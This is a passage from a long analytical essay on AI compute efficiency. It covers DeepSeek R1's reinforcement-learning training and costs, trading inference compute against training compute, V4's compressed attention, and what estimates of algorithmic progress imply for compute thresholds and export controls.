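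(1/*G*) Σᵢ [ min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ , clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A*ᵢ ) − *βD* ]

*ρ*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely increases the total. The clip function keeps *ρ*ᵢ within a set range, which removes the benefit of changing the model drastically after a single batch. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

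The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. In a test on a smaller model, the older method did much worse than GRPO at its default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is that saving. Guo and colleagues recommend it especially for training large models "with constrained resources". This is the clearest sign in R1 that a limited supply of compute influenced DeepSeek's choice of methods, although a laboratory with plenty of compute would also want the saving.

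The first result was an experimental model called R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, although nobody had trained it on long ones. The model increasingly went back over its own steps, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy jumped when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in training.

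The method depended on a strong starting model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers lengthened and made no meaningful progress on AIME. It worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which scored 22.3 percent on AIME, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of that model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* attributes the failures to weak models rarely earning a reward to learn from. If all 16 answers are wrong, GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. A laboratory that could run only small trials might have concluded that the approach did not work, which supports the view that a shortage of compute slows research.

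R1-Zero's output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. To produce R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train several much smaller models, a case of distillation.

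| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 759 | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SimpleQA, factual recall (%) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in programming, but it was well behind on factual recall, where longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The gap between V3 and R1 understates the effect of reasoning because V3's final training used data from an earlier model in the R1 series, so R1-Zero's rise from 15.6 percent is a better measure.

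### R1's training cost and the guess for o1

DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* describes R1 as the first large language model to pass peer review. The reinforcement learning and data generation took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours. The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, and it leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model using A100 chips. V3's official training cost $5.576 million, which brings the total for the two to about $5.9 million.

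Counted in operations, the addition was smaller still. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in all. Epoch AI put the average answer at 4,000 tokens and the cost at 8 operations per active parameter and token, which gives

5.3 × 10⁶ × 4,000 × 37 × 10⁹ × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 0.2 percent of V3's pre-training compute. Even if the answers were several times longer on average, the share would stay below 1 percent. The share of chip time was higher, at nearly 4 percent, because a chip that generates text one token at a time leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle.

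Epoch AI had published a much higher estimate, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, before DeepSeek disclosed these details. It had assumed 65,536 answers per step, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. The error has little effect on R1's total because V3's pre-training makes up most of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts that total at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same newsletter estimates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times as much as R1. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little compute. OpenAI has published no compute figure for either model. There is no good independent check, because Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* used the inflated estimate for R1 as its baseline for o1's reinforcement learning. R1 costs $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 costs $60, but these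 prices are a poor guide to training compute, since Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

The tenfold gap would be remarkable if real, because V3 appeared seven months after GPT-4o, and at RAND's long-run rate the compute needed for a given capability should fall by less than half in that time. But the claim depends on a guess about a competitor's model. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that the approach could work. Several developers followed o1 within months, and Epoch AI's newsletter repeats an unconfirmed account that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

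### Exchanging inference compute for training compute

A model can use extra compute at inference to reason for longer, or to answer the same question many times and return the most common answer. When software can check the result, such as by running tests on a program, a user can keep generating attempts until one succeeds.

These methods help only a model that can make use of the extra computation. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent of competition problems using an average of 711 tokens per problem, about a tenth as many as R1. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while it raised R1's from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. At least one of R1's 64 attempts was right on 90 percent of the problems. GPT-4o's separate attempts could not build on one another, whereas reinforcement learning had taught R1 to go back and correct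 itself within a single answer.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson proposed a rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, that a typical technique cuts either training or inference compute by a factor of ten in return for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives the range as 10 to 100 times more inference compute for a tenth of the training compute. It compared models on the GPQA science test. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

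Whether the exchange saves compute overall depends on how many answers people want. Suppose one model takes *T* operations to train and *I* for each answer, and a second reaches the same quality with *T*/10 to train and *kI* per answer. The second uses less in total as long as the number of answers is below

0.9*T* / ((*k* − 1)*I*)

For the 10-billion-parameter model described earlier, training takes as much compute as three billion answers. The second model uses less compute in total for up to about 208 million answers if *k* = 14, and up to about 27 million if *k* = 100. A company with a popular service will usually save compute by training more, while someone who needs only a few thousand very good answers will save it by training less and using more compute on each answer.

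MIRI found that, for a given amount of training compute, adding inference compute stops helping beyond some point. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on 60 AIME problems with token limits from 500 to 16,000. Accuracy rose from 28.2 percent at the lowest limit to 37.8 percent at 2,000 tokens, peaked at 12,000, and then declined.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the combined benefit of reasoning training and longer answers. It fits a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate for GPQA was about nine times what GPT-4o used. Across several models and three tests in mathematics and science, the central estimate was a gain of about tenfold, within a range from no gain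 to a hundredfold.

For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the extra thinking. Because these gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean about threefold from each. The thinking raised the number of output tokens 10 to 20 times, so its share of the gain took more tokens than the rule of thumb implies. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The tenfold figure comes from subjects where software can easily check answers. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit. Reasoning did little, for example, for creative writing or guessing where someone took a photograph.

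### V4 and the cost of long texts

Long reasoning requires a lot of computation for attention. For each new token, a standard model compares the current position with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total attention computation. The key-value cache also grows with the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two open-weight models, released that April, that DeepSeek designed to handle a million tokens at a time. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

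V3 had already shortened the cache entry for each token. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, using two schemes in different layers:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the entries of every *m* tokens into one, as a weighted average with weights the model learns. A fast scoring step then selects the *k* merged entries most relevant to the current token, and the model attends only to those.
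- Heavily compressed attention merges much larger groups of *m*′ tokens and attends to all the merged entries.

Both schemes also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these usually matter most. For a text of a million tokens, with the purely illustrative values *m* = 10, *k* = 1,000 and *m*′ = 100, standard attention would compare each new token with a million entries. The sparse scheme stores 100,000 entries and attends in full to 1,000 of them, while the heavily compressed scheme stores 10,000 and attends to them all. The sparse scheme preserves more detail but may leave out a passage that matters, and the heavily compressed scheme covers the whole text coarsely.

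DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. The figures for V4-Flash are 10 and 7 percent. Part of the saving comes from storing most of the cache as 8-bit numbers. V3.2 was already efficient, so DeepSeek also compares V4 with a common form of grouped-query attention, which stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. For a million tokens and V3's 61 layers, this comes to 250 gigabytes, more than three H100 chips can hold. V4's cache is about 2 percent of that size, or 5 gigabytes.

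These savings help a provider that is short of chips. If memory is the limit, cutting the cache to a tenth lets the same chips hold up to ten times as many very long conversations at once. If arithmetic is the limit, cutting the operations to 27 percent lets them process 3.7 times as many tokens. The gains shrink for short texts, where attention is a small part of the work. V4-Pro may even need more compute for these than V3, which uses only 37 billion parameters per token.

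DeepSeek says it chose the design because the computation that attention requires limits both long reasoning and long tasks. It does not mention a shortage of chips. Developers with plenty of chips face the same limit, and DeepSeek's comparisons at a million tokens include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 also dropped the rule that each token's experts must lie in at most four nodes, which was one of the clearest adaptations to the H800. New software overlaps communication with computation so closely that, by DeepSeek's calculation, each gigabyte per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the 50 gigabytes per second of V3's InfiniBand network would support about 307 trillion, close to the 340 trillion that each chip averaged in V3's training. DeepSeek tested this software on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, which would make sense for a company unsure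 of its chip supply.

The two V4 models also show how far more compute at inference can make up for less compute in training. V4-Flash used about a quarter of V4-Pro's training compute. With a larger thinking budget, it performed comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tests, but it remained behind on factual knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own.

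DeepSeek's engineers estimate that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, trails the leading models by about three to six months. They base this on standard reasoning tests, in which V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Inference compute improves results on such tests more than it does on most work, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. According to the unconfirmed minutes of the 2026 investor meeting, Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind.

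### Consequences for thresholds and export controls

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that what this shift means for oversight depends largely on where developers spend the inference compute. He thought that spending it on serving users would undermine rules based on training compute. He considered the effects ambiguous if developers spend it inside the laboratory, as DeepSeek did when R1-Zero generated millions of answers to learn from.

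A regulator who looked only at training compute would treat V3 and R1 as nearly the same model. V3's pre-training used about a third of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1 added little to the total. If Epoch AI's tenfold estimate applied to R1, the model would perform on mathematics and science tests like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. Epoch AI lacked the data to make this estimate for DeepSeek's models, but even a threefold gain would make R1 perform on these tests like a model trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

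Ord also expected heavy use of inference to make some dangers easier to contain. When each copy of a model needs more compute, a given number of chips can run fewer copies. Published or stolen parameters would then be less useful to anyone without many chips, and the first human-level systems would have less impact because few could run at once. Ord later softened part of this view, writing in the October 2025 version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that the change would only "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models.

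Researchers also disagree about how long the extra running cost will last. Ord compared two OpenAI charts of AIME scores. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the first gain through training would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, so users would have to keep paying for long answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the charts cannot support this conclusion, because they show few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis.

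Epoch AI's other work also suggests that the burden will not last. If half of the gain in the Claude models came from reasoning training, users keep that half without paying for extended thinking. V4's savings reduce the burden further by making each token of a long answer cheaper. Thresholds keep some value because of the limit MIRI found. If extra thinking stops helping at a point set by training compute, total training compute still indicates roughly how capable a model can become, and a regulator could lower the threshold to allow for the gain from reasoning.

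Export controls limit the use of AI better than thresholds do, but they mainly affect large-scale use. A Chinese company needs a great many chips to give long answers to millions of people, and Epoch AI's newsletter lists serving users among the things that less compute makes harder. A small group with a specific harmful purpose may need only a few thousand answers. DeepSeek's published instructions for R1 describe running it on 16 H800s, which would rent for $32 an hour at the price DeepSeek assumes. Ord's argument that running costs limit open-weight models is therefore weakest for the misuse that worries many regulators most.

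The controls also have to be based on the right properties of a chip. The H20 met the October 2023 performance limits but still ran trained models well. The December 2024 restrictions on high-bandwidth memory better target the capacity to serve models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a new index that compares chips for inference by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic performance.

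V4's methods let Chinese providers serve more users with the chips they have, which weakens the effect of the controls in absolute terms. But DeepSeek published the design and the code, so American companies can adopt any methods that are better than their own, and the gap in serving capacity may not narrow.

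## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Researchers call the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability algorithmic progress, and they count gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Whether DeepSeek-V3 beat the trend depended on the rate of this progress across the field. The same rate determines how long a compute threshold keeps covering the models lawmakers intended it to cover. Central estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because the studies measure different quantities.

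Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what some model has already done. It is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most advanced models that comes from better methods rather than extra compute. Measuring it requires knowing how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time. Catch-up progress is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. It also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective over time, because developers can reach the same capability with compute below the threshold.

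### Fitting lines and fitting equations

In the simpler method, the researcher picks one level of capability and lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates. If the lowest training compute was 10²⁵ FLOP one January and 10²⁴ FLOP the next, the compute needed fell by a factor of 10 in a year. This method measures catch-up progress and makes few assumptions, but one is that a test score means the same for old and new models.

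This method's weakness is that each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can distort the rate. In an extreme case given by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly on about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that rate would cut the required compute by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The rate is so high because Grok 4 had used a lot of compute for what it could do, not because methods improved that fast. The estimate also depends on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the method to image classifiers and found that the required compute halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 percent and every 0.67 months for 88 percent.

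The alternative is to fit an equation relating performance to compute and date to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimated rate will be wrong if the equation is wrong. Most versions assume that methods improve at a steady pace and that every laboratory has equally good methods at any date. Like the usual calculation of effective compute, they also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs.

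### What the studies found

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7× a year, which most writers round to 3×. Their equation was

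*L* = *E* + *A* / (*N* *q*ₙ)^α + *B* / (*D* *q*_d)^β

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *E* the error that no model can avoid, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The two *q* terms stand for the quality of the methods and grow exponentially with the calendar year. If *q*_d doubles, training on one trillion tokens reduces the error as much as training on two trillion did before.

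The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it ends before reasoning models appeared and leaves out everything after pre-training. Newer estimates have been slow to reach official documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still takes its figure of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

A test that suits one generation of models is too hard for the previous one and too easy for the next, so long series are scarce. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by linking 38 tests through the models that had taken several of them. Their program gave each of 179 models a capability and each test a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute *F* as

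*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* is the return to extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). They estimated *k* at 0.168, from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models of each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

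That trend includes models that reached the top simply because they used so much compute. When the researchers looked instead at models with the best methods of their time (the highest *b*), the central estimate rose to about 9× a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Much of that range comes from the choice of Llama generation used for *k*. The estimate is 4× with the Llama 2 value and 30× with the Llama 3.1 value. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute and were suspicious of the higher figure.

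*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, gives the fastest estimate. It fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used tests. Each level of the index gave a different rate. The median was 16× a year, and a mean that weighted the levels by the analyst's judgement was 57×, which the title rounds to 60×. The median is the safer number because the rates are highly skewed, and Epoch AI notes that one level gave 30,000× a year. For the following year, MIRI expected 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

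These figures are higher than the 2024 estimate partly because they cover later training stages as well as pre-training. They also include the better scores of reasoning models but not the inference compute those models use. And developers increasingly train for the tests themselves, so the gap between new and old models is larger on the tests than in ordinary use.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how the cost of running models has changed. It took prices from April 2024 onwards and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a test, because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. It then fitted an equation that predicts price from test score and date. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper chips and competition between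 sellers accounted for some of that fall. To remove both effects, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3× a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues against treating the match with the 2024 figure for training as confirmation, because the other figure measures the fall in compute needed to run a model, which the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

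Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study and the benchmark-linking paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and the guess liable to change from day to day. The guess is supported mainly by the fact that several methods with different weaknesses all give a rate of several times a year.

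### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP will be able to train it once better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. If that amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, this will take ln 100 / ln *r* years.

| Estimate | Fall in training compute per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training only | 3× | 4.2 |
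| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 2.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best methods | 9× | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 1.1 |

If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, it takes 6.6 years to fall by a factor of 100. At the high end, where it falls by a factor of 50 each year, it takes 1.2 years. A legislature can amend a compute threshold in six years but would struggle to do so in one.

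*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, uses the range of 3× to 60× and concludes that compute thresholds will have to fall and that the necessary compute will eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Both conclusions follow if the rate holds. But the rate was measured over two years on mid-sized models, so it may not apply to the next hundredfold reduction in the compute needed to match the largest ones, and there are specific reasons to doubt that it will.

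### Bias from the choices of laboratories

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, attacks the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at a given date. If they don't, each has an advantage or handicap, *ε*, that the data do not record. Keeping only the part of the 2024 equation that concerns data and taking logarithms gives

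ln *L* = ln *B* − *β* ln *D* − *β*ᵧ *t* − *βε*

where *t* is the date and the rate of progress is *β*ᵧ/*β*. The statistical program sees *L*, *D* and *t* but not *ε*. That would do no harm if *ε* had nothing to do with *D*. Laboratories, however, decide how much data and compute to use after finding out, in small experiments, how good their methods are.

If the laboratories with the best methods train on less data because they can lead without more, small datasets seem to do nearly as well as large ones. The program then sets *β* too low, which understates how much data matters, and overstates the rate of progress. If the best laboratories also have the most data, it sets *β* too high and understates progress. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent when the correlation between *ε* and dataset size was −0.5, and at 16.5 percent when it was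 +0.5.

The size of the bias in the real data is unknown. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, *β* is about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 in their 2024 study. Taken at face value, the difference means they overstated the growth rate ninefold. Growth of 3× a year would shrink to about 1.13×, and the hundredfold improvement in the example would take 38 years. Whitfill presents the ninefold figure only as a first pass, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute their low *β* to the size of the models in their data. Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

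The benchmark-linking paper partly avoids the problem by estimating the return to compute within families of models that share a recipe, but the estimate relies on twelve models from one company. Although fitting lines doesn't require an estimate of *β*, laboratories still chose the sizes of the models on the line with their own methods in mind.

### Gains that grow with scale

It is also unclear what improved to produce rates this high. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

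Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They put older parts back into a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual effects gave a saving of 21.7× over the design that preceded the Transformer, but the gains overlapped, and the combined saving was only 7.9×. Even with generous allowances from other studies for untested changes, such as mixture-of-experts and better data, the total was less than 100×. The 2024 estimate implied about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

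Most of the difference disappeared when they varied the amount of compute. The earlier design, the LSTM, reads a text in order and carries a running summary forward. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each, in which the avoidable error is proportional to compute raised to a negative power. The power was −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern Transformer. Because the Transformer's error falls faster, its advantage increases with compute *C*:

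advantage ∝ *C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the saving was 7.9× at a loose error target and 29× at a stricter one. The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation because its advantage grows with compute. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017 components and one with modern components improved at nearly the same rate as compute grew, so the later refinements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

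The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that parameters and data should grow together. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the results diverge as runs get larger.

On the trend line used in the study, a leading model in 2023 was trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that level, switching to the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together they cut it by a factor of about 3,400, or 2.1 a year. The savings from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction depend on the amount of compute, and these two changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

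These totals rest on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. At 40 training tokens per parameter, training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves have to hold for up to 65,000 times more compute. If the difference between the two exponents is up to a quarter smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of the paper estimated more than 20,000×. The share that depends on scale varies less and stays above half throughout the range. Researchers may have tuned LSTMs less carefully than Transformers for large runs, which would exaggerate the gap.

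The finding also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. If a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers uses more compute each year, its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series shows no yearly improvement, because Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving. Much of what the 2024 study recorded as a steady flow of new ideas may have been the growing advantage of one idea, the 2017 Transformer, as models used more compute.

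### The case for data

Better data is the main rival explanation. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. On this account, much of Qwen3's lead on tests would come from training on material similar to the test questions.

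In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much newer training data and newer model recipes each reduce the compute needed for a given capability. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of text, starting with GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText and ending with OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. They report in *pretraining progress is mostly data* that newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two cut it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, much less than the 44× expected from multiplying the separate factors.

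The experiment varies data and methods separately, which observational studies cannot do, and it avoids the bias Whitfill describes because the researchers chose the compute themselves. But at 10¹⁹ FLOP it is too small to show two effects that Patel and Han expect. Careful filtering should help small models most, since large ones have room for mediocre text, and many changes to model design should help mainly by making very large runs possible. The experiment's public datasets also leave out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, on which leading developers spend heavily.

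Both explanations are probably partly right. Ho leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent gains, because capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and a scale-dependent method cannot improve results much unless someone scales it up.

### Developers who cannot scale

Which explanation dominates matters a great deal to a developer with a fixed supply of chips. If a new method improves on today's as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, with the same difference in slope, its advantage grows with compute. Suppose that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method matches a run with a hundred times more compute using the old one. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the factor is only about 17, so a developer limited to that amount gets the equivalent of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the old method. To reach a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method, the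 developer would need about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise the research on scale-dependence as pre-training efficiency gains of 1.5× a year for small runs and 2.5× a year at the frontier. At 1.5×, a hundredfold improvement takes about 11 years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses earlier, higher estimates from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who increased their compute along the historical trend and every 13 months for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the slower progress came from the switch to the Transformer, which was a one-time gain.

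Mixture-of-experts, DeepSeek's main saving in arithmetic, may also bring larger gains as compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues treated it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain increased with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may be another such method, since it failed on DeepSeek's smallest general models. Small laboratories would gain less from these methods and could easily overlook them.

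Gains from data could have the opposite pattern. According to a paper cited by Forethought, the benefit of filtering data shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. If so, careful data selection favours small developers, and a shortage of chips would be a good reason to specialise in it.

Policies that limit compute look weaker the faster the compute needed for a given capability falls. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because its drafters expect required compute to fall threefold a year. Forethought replies that if most past gains depended on scale, efficiency would improve more slowly than that under a cap, so the cap would stay effective longer and the case for policing research would be weaker. This argument applies to methods that need scale, but not to better data or distillation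 from existing models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past efficiency gains may have depended on scale because growing compute led researchers to favour methods suited to large runs. They suggest that a lasting constraint might redirect researchers' effort to methods suited to small runs, as the induced-innovation hypothesis predicts. The record from a decade of growing compute may therefore understate what developers could achieve if that growth stopped.

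### Whether progress was faster where compute was scarcer

None of these series can answer that question, because they pool all developers by date instead of separating them by access to chips. The nearest thing to a test is a study of differences between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, excluding reasoning models. It models each score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as a function of training compute, period of release and developer. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. The study treats the remaining differences between developers as differences in their own efficiency, measured against a group of small developers.

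Chinese companies do not stand out for efficiency in the study's estimates, although they should if scarcity breeds efficiency. DeepSeek used compute an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the small developers, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that it had any advantage. For the other Chinese developers, the study's coefficients imply about 7 times the small developers' efficiency for Alibaba's Qwen models and 23 times for 01.AI. For American companies, they imply about 5 times for Meta, 6 for Google, 60 for Microsoft and 61 for the chipmaker Nvidia, the last two being the highest in the data.

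The ranking is only a rough guide to a company's skill or economy with compute. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic text, and the study counts the benefit of good data or a stronger teacher model as the company's own efficiency. DeepSeek's result also depends on which models are included. Among the larger half of the models from major developers, the coefficients imply that DeepSeek is as efficient as Google and about seven times as efficient as Meta, which fits the earlier comparison between V3 and Llama 3.1.

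Mertens and colleagues also checked whether developers of smaller models were more efficient. They estimated a sizeable advantage, but too imprecisely to rule out chance. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about the effects of scarcity, since Microsoft and Nvidia build small models by choice rather than for lack of compute.

A proper test would compare rates of improvement before and after a shortage began, both for developers who faced it and for those who did not. Mertens and colleagues give each company a single level of efficiency for the whole period because they had too few models per company to see whether it changed. Researchers would need several models from each developer from before and after the shortage began, with reliable figures for training compute, including the later stages of training. They would also need to know how many chips each developer could use, given stockpiles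 and smuggling, and which models were trained on a stronger model's outputs.

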